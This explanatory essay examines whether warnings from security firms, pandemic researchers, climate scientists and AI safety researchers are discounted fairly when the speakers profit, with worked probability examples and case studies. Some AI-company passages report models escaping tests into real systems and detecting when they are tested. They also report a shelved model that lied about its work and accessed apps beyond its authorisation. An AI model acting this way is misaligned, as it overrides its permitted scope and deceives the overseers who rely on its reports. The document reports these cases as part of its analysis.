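# How cybersecurity, pandemic, climate and AI researchers have answered the charge that their warnings serve their own interests

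## Who warns, who pays them, and what the charge says

The self-interest charge is the claim that a warning deserves less weight because the people giving it gain if others believe it. Four groups often face this charge: companies that sell computer security, researchers and advisers on pandemics, climate scientists, and AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm. They warn of dangers that most people cannot inspect for themselves.

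Members of all four groups have tried to answer the charge. Some gave up money or disclosed where their money came from. Others let outsiders investigate them or repeat their analysis, kept funders away from the results, or made predictions that anyone could check later. Such practices can make a warning more accurate or more believable, but not necessarily both. How much they can help also depends on what the speaker stands to gain, which differs considerably among the four groups.

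### Security companies

Security companies sell protection against the threats they warn about. Gartner (2025), a market research firm, put world spending on information security at $213 billion for 2025, up from $193 billion the year before. Software Strategies Blog reported a newer Gartner forecast of $276.1 billion for 2027. CrowdStrike, one of the larger sellers, took in $1.58 billion in the quarter to October 2026, including $1.50 billion from subscriptions, according to the summary of its regulatory filing in secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

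Warnings help sell those subscriptions. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, CrowdStrike listed as marketing its regular reports on the industry, its public education about threats and its naming of hacker groups. It told investors that sales could suffer if cyberattacks "were to decline, or be perceived to decline". It also described its emergency service for hacked organisations as a "strong lead generation engine" for its software.

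American companies list almost every conceivable risk in these reports, so one line about falling attacks is weak evidence of motive. CrowdStrike also listed an opposite risk, that customers may trust its software less if it raises alarms about attacks that do not exist. A security company therefore has some reason to avoid false alarms. That reason is probably weaker for public warnings, because a customer will notice a false alarm on its own network long before it notices an exaggerated account of the danger worldwide.

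The BBC's *Security firms 'overstate hackers' abilities to boost sales'* reported on a speech in early 2017 by Ian Levy, then technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Levy accused security companies of exaggerating hackers' abilities in order to sell, and objected to letting "massively incentivised companies" define how the public sees the problem.

Analysts who write threat reports do not personally receive the company's revenue, and CrowdStrike lost $162.5 million in the year to January 2026. But its pay packages include bonuses or commission and company shares on top of salary, and subscriptions fund nearly all of that pay.

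### Pandemic researchers and advisers

In American health research, a grant normally goes to the scientist's employer, which may then charge part of the scientist's salary to it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, caps the salary rate that a grant can support at $228,000 a year (*Guidance on Salary Limitation for Grants and Cooperative Agreements FY 2026*). A university may pay a scientist more than that, as NC State's *Understanding the NIH Salary Cap for 2026* (2026) explains, but it must cover the excess from non-federal money.

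If a professor earns $300,000 a year and spends half the year on an NIH project, the university can charge the grant at most $114,000 of that half-year's salary and has to find the other $36,000 itself. The professor's salary is the same whether the whole grant is worth $500,000 or $5 million. If the grant ends, though, the university has to find another $114,000, and a professor without a permanent post may well lose the job. GHTC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for global health research, recorded that in June 2025 NIH terminated a network of centres for research on emerging infectious diseases, and with it the support for an antiviral research network that the University of Washington led across several continents.

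Unlike research funding, consulting fees go to the individual. The conflict statement in a paper on flu treatment, *Antiviral Prescription in Children With Influenza in US Emergency Departments*, lists the two separately. One investigator declared consulting work for six drug and vaccine makers, and research money that four companies had paid to support the university. AstraZeneca and Pfizer appear on both lists. The statement doesn't say how much any company paid.

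Critics say that virus researchers talk up the risk of another outbreak to keep getting grants, and that advisers recommend drugs and vaccines made by companies that pay them.

### Climate scientists

Most climate scientists work at universities or government agencies and fund their research with public grants. Henry Payne, writing in *National Review*, called this money a "gravy train" and argued that it threatens scientific integrity more than the energy industry's funding does, because governments and foundations pay only for research that favours regulation.

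Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts common arguments against climate science, gives the usual reply in *Climate scientists would make more money in other careers*. The reply is that climate scientists earn ordinary academic salaries, and that the large sums in the headlines are budgets, most of which never reach the scientist. In the early 2010s, the average tenured professor in Penn State's geosciences department made about $120,000 and a new hire a little under $70,000, and the oil industry would have paid more.

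Scott Mandia, a college teacher who writes about climate, went through one such budget line by line. The proposal was for $437,232 from NASA over three years to train 135 schoolteachers to use climate data.

| Where the money would go | Amount over three years |
|---|---|
| Costs of the teachers taking part | $152,679 |
| Pay for six investigators | $204,490 |
| Indirect costs (administration and other fees) | $76,064 |
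| Outside assessment of the teaching materials | $4,000 |

The lead investigator's share of the $437,000 came to $49,175, or about $16,400 a year. That is a real personal benefit, but it is much smaller than the grant itself. This was a proposal for teacher training, and research projects divide their money differently.

The bigger problem with the reply is that modest salaries don't answer Payne's complaint, which was that funders choose which research happens, not that scientists get rich. A reader commenting under the Skeptical Science page reported seeing the same complaint on investors' forums, where people said that only believers in man-made warming get funded and that they then review each other's papers. Another reader answered that research funded by Exxon and the US Navy had reached the same conclusion as the rest. If that is right, it is a much better answer than the salary figures,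 because it compares results across funders who wanted different things.

### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers have the most mixed income of the four groups. Some work at companies that build the systems they warn about, where the personal gain can be enormous. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose leaders have long warned about AI's dangers, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Shortly before the listing, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder held about 240 million shares. Pollard (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many of the 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares. The founders say they will give away 80% of their holdings, $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes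 the pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

Outside the companies, much of the money comes from philanthropy, and one donor gives far more than the others. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, credits the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with $409 million in 2025 and expects about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy came next in 2025 with $60 million. Some of the philanthropic money also rises and falls with the value of AI companies. Coefficient's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard noted that, according to a spokesperson, the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in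 2025, but Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026.

Governments are the other big funder. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada and other countries set up their own programmes. Philanthropic giving has jumped since then and may again exceed government funding. The same analysis counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups, whose investors expect a return.

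Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI and takes no side on AI policy, shows how far salaries can depend on one donor. Its *Funders* page records a gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That money goes to the organisation, not directly to researchers, but Coefficient's gifts since 2022 total about $47.8 million, or about 95% of all donations for which the page gives a figure. Epoch AI also does paid work for companies and governments, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks.

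As of 2026, critics of the AI companies still say that talk of catastrophe advertises how powerful the product is and prepares the ground for regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some firms in it, shape rules for their own benefit. Researchers who depend on donations face a charge closer to the one made against climate researchers, that nobody would fund them without the danger.

### What counts as a gain

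Money arrives in different forms, and some gains are not money at all.

| Gain | Who receives it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | The company, and its staff through bonuses and commission | Customers who feel threatened |
| Grants and donations | The university or nonprofit, which pays salaries from them | Funders who think the problem matters |
| Consulting fees | The individual | Clients who find the advice useful |
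| Shares | The individual | Investors' view of the company |
| Career | The individual | Journals, hiring committees, colleagues |
| Influence | The individual or the organisation | Officials and journalists who listen |
| Being proved right | The individual | Events |

The interests in the last few rows rarely appear on a disclosure form. Someone who has warned of a pandemic for twenty years has a lot to lose by changing their mind, even on a fixed salary with no outside income.

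The table also shows why receiving money is weaker evidence for the charge than it seems. The charge requires that the speaker gains if others believe the warning, which isn't always true. A climate scientist who only wanted more grants might do better to stress how much remains unknown, since a settled question needs less research. An AI company's shares might rise because a warning makes its models sound powerful, or fall because the warning brings regulation. For a security company, though, the link between fear and sales is fairly direct.

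### Three claims in one

People who make the self-interest charge usually run three claims together:

1. The speaker gains if others believe the warning.
2. The gain changed what the speaker said.
3. The warning is therefore false.

Company filings, grant budgets and donor lists can establish whether a speaker gains from a warning. A person has a conflict of interest when their gain could sway a judgement that others rely on. Finding such a conflict shows that the speaker gains, but not that the gain swayed their judgement.

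To show that the gain changed the message, a critic needs evidence that people with no stake reached a milder conclusion on the same question, or that the speaker said something different in private or before the money came. Levy offered evidence of roughly this kind, though one case cannot establish a habit across an industry. Security companies' marketing showed hackers as masterminds, while an attack on a British telecoms firm the year before had used a technique older than the teenager suspected of it. Comparing researchers with people who have no stake can also mislead, because someone already frightened of AI or of new viruses is more likely to go into the field, so the belief may have come before the salary.

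Whether the warning is false depends on the danger, not on the speaker's income. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a belief is wrong because of where it came from. Levy accused companies of exaggerating attacks but did not commit this fallacy, since Levy also recommended defences against those attacks in the same speech.

### Trust, credibility and trustworthiness

Credibility is how much an audience believes a source, and trustworthiness is how much the source deserves to be believed. A charming salesman may be believed far more than he deserves, and an accurate but disliked scientist far less. Trust here means an audience's willingness to depend on a source for things the audience cannot check.

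Researchers who survey trust in scientists commonly divide it into four parts: competence (do they know their subject?), integrity (are they honest?), benevolence (do they care about other people's interests?) and openness (do they listen, and let others see how they work?). The *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), an experiment whose designers registered their plan in April 2026 before collecting any data, measures each part with three questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and averages the four results into one score. One of the 20 texts being tested corrects mistaken beliefs about how much money climate science receives and from whom, which comes close to a direct test of the salary and grant reply.

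The self-interest charge is mainly about scientists' integrity and benevolence. A critic can think a virologist is brilliant and still believe she has been bought. An average score can hide this distinction. Scores of 90 for competence, 30 for integrity, 60 for benevolence and 60 for openness average 60, as do scores of 60 on all four, but only the first set suggests that respondents suspect dishonesty. All four scores measure credibility, which is how respondents judge scientists, and scientists may deserve better or worse.

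A practice that reassures the public may not reassure policymakers, and vice versa. Most people see a warning in the news or in an advertisement and have little time to investigate it. Policymakers can order an inquiry, demand the data or go through the budget, and they have interests of their own. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reported that staff at the US institute that funds most federal research on infectious disease were told in early 2026 to drop the phrase "pandemic preparedness". The head of NIH and two colleagues had set out a new direction for the institute to restore trust, and the reason they gave in print was that its work had failed to prevent the last pandemic. Fuller disclosure of who paid the researchers would not have answered that objection.

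## What a warning is worth when the speaker profits from it

When a speaker profits from a warning, listeners have good reason to give it less weight. How much less depends mainly on how often that speaker would give the same warning about something harmless.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 possible dangers, of which 200 are serious, so a danger picked at random has a 20% chance of being serious. A disinterested expert looks at all of them and warns about 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the other 800. That makes 180 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so a danger this expert warns about has a 180 in 260 chance of being serious, or about 69%.

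An expert who sells protection might catch slightly more of the serious dangers than one who doesn't, say 95%, but also warn about 60% of the harmless cases. If 200 of 1,000 cases are serious, that expert gives 190 correct warnings and 480 false alarms, so a case they warn about has only about a 28% chance of being serious. If they warned about every case, the chance would be 20%, the same as without a warning.

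Now suppose a disinterested checker goes through the seller's 670 warnings, and confirms 80% of the real dangers and 10% of the false ones.

| Who has warned | Serious dangers | False alarms | Chance that the danger is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Disinterested expert | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Interested expert | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| Someone who always warns | 200 | 800 | 20% |
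| Interested expert, confirmed by the checker | 152 | 48 | 76% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any of the four groups. But even the interested expert's warning raised the estimated chance of serious danger from 20% to 28%. A warning would lower that estimate only if the expert warned more often about harmless things than about serious ones. The interested expert's warning counts for less because of the false alarms. A seller with a false alarm rate of 10% would deserve about as much belief as the disinterested expert, despite the income. And if the danger is bad enough, a 28% chance is enough to act on.

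The same expert's silence is very informative, because only 10 of the 330 dangers they don't warn about (3%) are serious. If a security company tells a customer not to bother with something, the customer should probably believe it.

The checker adds so much because the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the seller's. Suppose instead that the two share funders or assumptions, and that the checker goes along with the seller half the time. The checker then confirms 90% of real dangers and 55% of false ones, and the chance that the danger is real when both warn of it drops from 76% to about 39%.

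### Cheap talk

The example treats everyone's habits as fixed, but in practice speakers and listeners adjust to each other. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the result of this adjustment when an expert knows something the listener doesn't and gives a message that is free to send and that the listener can't verify. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

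Wolitzky (2024) gives a simple version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course. Suppose a danger's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The listener wants a response that matches the severity, while the expert always wants a response 10 points higher. If the listener believed the expert's figures, the expert would add 10 to each. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the expert would then add 20, and soon the exact figures would mean nothing.

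The expert can still credibly send a rougher message, saying only whether the severity is below or above 30. Listeners who hear "below 30" respond with the average of that range, 15, and those who hear "above 30" respond with 65. An expert who sees a severity of exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At any lower severity the expert prefers 15, and at any higher severity 65, so the expert never gains by lying.

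In symbols, if θ is the severity, *a* the response and *b* the gap between what the two sides want, the listener's payoff is −(θ − *a*)² and the expert's is −(θ + *b* − *a*)². Each boundary between messages follows from the two before it:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

If the first two boundaries are 0 and 30 and the gap is 10, the next boundary is 60 − 0 + 40 = 100, the top of the scale, so there is room for only two messages. A gap of 5 leaves room for three, and with a gap of 25 or more, messages convey no information.

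The expert loses from this too. Listeners allow for the bias, so their average response is 50, the same as the average severity. The expert gets no extra response overall, and the response matches the danger less closely, which is worse for both sides. An honest expert with a known financial interest would therefore want a way to be believed. Blanket cynicism can also sustain itself, because if nobody listens, experts have no reason to choose their words carefully, which leaves people with no reason to listen.

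All this assumes that listeners know how far the expert's interests differ from theirs and correct for the difference sensibly, which is hard for someone reading the news.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and verifiable facts at the other, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the verifiable case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). If listeners know what the speaker wants and assume the worst about anything missing, the speaker does best to reveal everything. For example, if a company publishes results for only three of the year's four quarters, buyers are likely to assume the missing quarter was terrible, so the company would rather publish that quarter's results if they were merely poor.

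Less shrewd listeners can still learn the truth if several interested parties compete to inform them and those parties' interests are opposed enough. An oil company and an environmental foundation might check each other's claims, but ten companies selling the same protection don't do much of that.

### Why costly acts carry information

Anyone can say "I really mean it", so listeners learn very little from it. Giving up a large sum of money is stronger evidence of sincerity, because sincere people are more likely to do it. If 30% of sincere employees would resign and forfeit their shares over a danger, and only 3% of insincere ones would, such a resignation increases the odds that the employee is sincere tenfold.

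A sacrifice is evidence of a speaker's sincerity because insincere people would be less willing to make it. Its size matters only so far as it creates that difference. Losing a million dollars means little to a billionaire, and a sacrifice that also brings fame or a better job may appeal to insincere people as well.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. In the worked example, a sacrifice that removed all doubt about the seller's motives might raise the estimated chance of serious danger from 28% to 69%, the figure for the disinterested expert. It couldn't raise the estimate further, because disinterested experts also give false alarms.

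### Three stories about the AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, asked what they had to gain, and critics had three main answers.

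One argument is that warnings of danger help to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that companies with enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Customers would presumably expect such a technology to handle everyday tasks like answering email. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, called the coverage of such warnings "free marketing". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, grants that the risks can be real as well as profitable, and thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

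Another answer is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that AI companies were more comfortable with unproven threats than with subjects like surveillance and military AI, which already kills people. Writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared the companies with cigarette makers in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives point to a much bigger future harm.

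Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European official papers on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 never mentioned the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, some executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By that September, the president of the European Commission was repeating warnings of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

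This shows that the warnings spread at about the time that support for strict rules weakened, but not that one caused the other, and Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned it together. The claim that talk of extinction distracts from other subjects also fits 2026 less well. The Associated Press listed hacking by AI models among those subjects, but Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves announced that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Shoker's complaint about attention could still be right, even if the companies are sincere and the danger is real.

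The third answer is regulatory capture. Strict rules might benefit companies that can afford to comply with them and that help write them. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

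President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks also told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for anything in return. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, on the conservative site Townhall, reported the same challenge, in which Sacks asked why the companies would need the government's permission. Sacks would rather hold companies liable for harm than have officials approve their models.

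Sacks was in effect asking for a sacrifice. A company that slows down alone bears the whole loss while its rivals carry on, and if they would build the dangerous system anyway, its sacrifice may not make anyone safer. A sincere company might well refuse for that reason, so a refusal is weak evidence of insincerity.

The people dismissing the warnings have interests too. AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, Trump has made deals that tie the economy more closely to technology companies, and Sacks is a technology investor. A reassurance from someone who gains if AI grows quickly deserves the same kind of skepticism as a warning from someone who gains from fear.

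### How well the replies hold up

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, called all three stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He gave three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and the warnings would make an incredibly stupid plot.

For the views of outside experts, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award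 for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In 2023, both began warning the public about catastrophe.

This is the most useful of the three replies because it offers something like the checker in the worked example, but it is unclear how independent this checker is.

People in AI safety are not very independent of the AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to treat AI as one of the most neglected dangers. People who leave the companies to work at nonprofits often come from the same circles and learned the same arguments, and some of their pay comes from donors whose fortunes are tied to AI shares. On the effective altruism forum, a reader replying to Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*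 complained of the movement's "all-too-close ties to the AI industry".

Self-selection makes this worse. People who already fear AI are more likely to join the field, so their agreement that AI is dangerous mostly reflects who chose to work in it.

The survey is better evidence because it covered AI researchers in general. People usually go into AI because they find it exciting or useful, so self-selection should, if anything, make them less worried. But they aren't wholly independent, since they read the same news as everyone else, and people with strong views may be more likely to answer a survey about AI's future. Alexander also gives no separate figure for company employees, so the survey shows that outsiders are worried, but not that they are as worried as company employees.

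Some of Alexander's details are less convincing. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, just after saying that Hinton had quit a job at Google. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. That counts a little against Alexander's claim that experts agree, but also against the idea that warning of danger helps sell AI, since LeCun has a product to sell too.

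But people who share a social circle don't necessarily share a commercial interest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Those researchers may share some of Anthropic's assumptions, but they are not promoting the company.

Alexander argues that the leaders' views came first, and gives detailed evidence for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a conversation about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence that fills 62 pages of transcript. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead.

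Amodei therefore warned of the danger, and to some extent argued for the remedy, before the money came. That makes it very hard to believe that he invented the danger to sell Claude. It doesn't show that he is right, and his shares could still influence smaller judgements, such as which rules to support or whether Anthropic's models are safe enough to release.

The same history reflects less well on OpenAI. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as a policy adviser, recalled presenting a plan for a coalition of AI labs to OpenAI's executives in 2017. Hedley said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

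The remaining claim is that the plot would be stupid. This claim has some merit, since most industries try hard not to tell the public that their products might kill everyone. After one Anthropic researcher resigned with such a warning, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI.

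Investors were less put off. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, though the price later fell substantially. As with the risks in CrowdStrike's annual report, one line in a prospectus is weak evidence of a sales pitch, but it evidently didn't stop investors from buying. Someone might also adopt a plan even though it is foolish. And the argument doesn't address Serazio's version, in which the companies profit from warnings they sincerely believe.

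Alexander's replies are enough to reject the claim that AI companies made up the danger. They don't show how much to discount what a company says about its own models, the subject on which outsiders know least and the company has the most to gain.

### Two resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly once AI matched humans in every area. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused and, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Alexander puts the possible loss at $2 million.

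Getahun reported in Business Insider that staff who didn't sign could lose shares they had already earned, but that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never enforced this. What Kokotajlo's refusal to sign reveals about him depends on what he expected to lose at the time, and he could hardly have counted on OpenAI backing down. Refusing also kept him free to criticise OpenAI, which matters much more to someone who intends to warn people than to someone who doesn't.

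When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that this was no marketing stunt. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by talking up Anthropic's value.

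The timing makes this unusually good evidence of sincerity, because someone who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited two months. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who left other companies over safety after years of work and had presumably collected their shares by then.

However, Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, his former employer. Those shares might rise if warnings make the whole industry look powerful, but they would probably fall if warnings lead to a pause. Since he was calling for a slowdown and criticised OpenAI by name, the shares look like a weak motive for exaggerating.

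Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried about what pressure to win would do later. He also described models that detect when someone is testing them. His resignation is good evidence that he believes the forecast, but he wasn't exposing hidden wrongdoing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems under control, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's admission carries more weight because it was awkward to make shortly before a share sale.

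A listener can't judge from any of this how large the danger is. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, while Hinton, who also gave up a job to warn people, has said between 10% and 50%. Both are evidently sincere, but what they gave up doesn't show whose estimate is better.

Coxon's sacrifice did not win over every critic, either. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, published on the conservative site The Daily Wire, treated his interviews as a pitch for government regulation. Serazio counted his posts as part of the industry's sales pitch, whether he intended that or not. A critic who thinks any warning helps the industry will still think so no matter how much the speaker gave up.

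### A shelved model

Companies can also take costly actions. Two weeks after Sacks's challenge, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model fell just short of the bar for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

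OpenAI presumably lost some sales by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but probably fewer than the headlines suggest. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it had other new products to sell. The cancelled model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Lying and overstepping in that kind of work would annoy paying customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have cancelled it too.

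OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is also harder to check than Coxon's resignation. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard for passing them and described the results, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the decision was. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company a fair bit of credit, noting that it had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns, but thought a private company shouldn't make such decisions.

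The cancellation is still some evidence that OpenAI's safety talk is not only for show, and stronger evidence than another essay from its chief executive would have been. We learn more from it about OpenAI's willingness to delay a flawed product than about whether AI could end civilisation.

### Climate researchers' carbon footprints

Audiences can be unmoved by a speaker's sacrifice even when it is good evidence, and they can be persuaded by acts that require little sacrifice and aren't good evidence. Experiments about climate researchers give some idea of what audiences respond to.

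In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine attending a talk by a leading climate researcher. The researcher's publications and advice about saving energy were always the same, but he recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. In half of the versions, he then told the audience that he had a modest home, efficient appliances and green electricity. In the other half, he had a large home and a high energy bill, without efficient appliances or green electricity.

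On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, participants gave the frugal researcher +0.51 on average and the wasteful one +0.07. That is a large difference, given that a researcher's household bills have no bearing on whether he is right about the climate.

Part of the difference in credibility comes from how Attari and colleagues measured it. One of their six questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, which is almost exactly what the two versions varied. But even if everyone had gone from full agreement to full disagreement on that question, the score would have moved by only 0.33, and it moved by 0.44. So answers to some of the other questions, which covered things like his sincerity and the quality of his advice, must have changed too.

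The effect on support for his policies was much smaller, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

In another experiment, with 1,772 people, the researcher had once been wasteful but had since reformed, either partly or completely. The researcher's credibility recovered almost completely, to about the level of someone who had always been frugal, and partial reform restored it about as well as complete reform. For home energy, partial reform meant efficient light bulbs and a different thermostat setting, while complete reform meant a smaller house, better insulation and solar panels.

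This fits poorly with the theory of costly acts. An insincere speaker could easily install light bulbs, so doing it is very weak evidence of sincerity, yet it seems to have increased belief about as much as moving house did. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* describes a similar mismatch in the group's earlier work, where listeners cared more about how researchers used energy at home than about their flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's footprint. People seem to respond more to whether speakers follow their own advice than to how much they give up to follow it.

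The experiments tested hypocrisy, not profit, so they don't show how an audience would react to a researcher who turned down a grant or gave up shares. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans overall. They answered right after reading about an imaginary talk, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Policymakers may care less than the participants did about a speaker's private habits. Attari and colleagues cite research in which legislators responded far more to organised activists than to public opinion.

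## How security companies overstated cybercrime losses, and who corrected them

In May 2009 President Obama warned that criminals had stolen intellectual property worth up to $1 trillion from businesses in a single year. The number came from a press release by McAfee, which sells antivirus software. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), reporting for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, traced it from the company's marketing staff to the White House and found that researchers who had worked on McAfee's study did not believe it.

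### McAfee's trillion dollars

McAfee put one of its public relations officials, Sal Viveros, in charge of a report on data theft. A marketing company surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world, and computer scientists at Purdue University analysed the answers. The companies reported losing an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property each in 2008, or about $4.6 billion in total, a figure Purdue University (2009) included in its announcement of the study.

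McAfee projected in its press release that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion, a number that wasn't in the report. A group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff had multiplied the average loss per company, $4.6 million, by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. A total of $1 trillion would require about 217,000 such companies.

Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw a draft of the press release a few days before publication and raised concerns. She told the reporters she had almost certainly called the number unsupportable, but Viveros said Purdue never told McAfee so. Eugene Spafford, who led the Purdue centre, was "really kind of appalled" when he saw the number in the news. McAfee had listed Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering, as a contributor, but he learned of the number only when the company announced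 it, and he called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

The outside researchers had analysed the survey but had no part in the multiplication that produced McAfee's estimate. Their involvement therefore did not make the estimate more accurate, but their names made it more believable and helped it spread. Melissa Hathaway, who ran Obama's cybersecurity review, said she had been comfortable with the estimate because it seemed to come from Purdue. She grew wary once she asked how McAfee had arrived at it.

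Keith Alexander, head of the National Security Agency, was still citing the $1 trillion figure in July 2012. He also said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, and credited Symantec, another antivirus company, which had only repeated that estimate. Maass and Rajagopalan traced the $250 billion figure from Symantec to the FBI, then to the US Trade Representative, and then to a US Chamber of Commerce paper, which credited the FBI.

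### From $3 trillion to $10.5 trillion

Cybersecurity Ventures, which publishes security market forecasts, produced the next famous series of estimates. It put the yearly cost of cybercrime at $3 trillion for 2015, $6 trillion for 2021 and $10.5 trillion for 2025. The last figure is roughly a tenth of the world's annual economic output.

In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*, Gary Warner (2021), an academic who studies cybercrime, traced the whole series back to the $3 trillion figure, for which Cybersecurity Ventures had cited a 2016 blog post by a Microsoft manager. The manager had attributed it to the World Economic Forum, but the Forum's 2014 report, written with the consultancy McKinsey, contains no estimate of what cybercrime costs. It describes a scenario in which attackers get ahead of defenders, governments and companies respond with restrictive rules, and the rules slow innovation.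 In this scenario, the world might have missed out on a total of about $3 trillion in benefits from technologies such as cloud computing by 2020.

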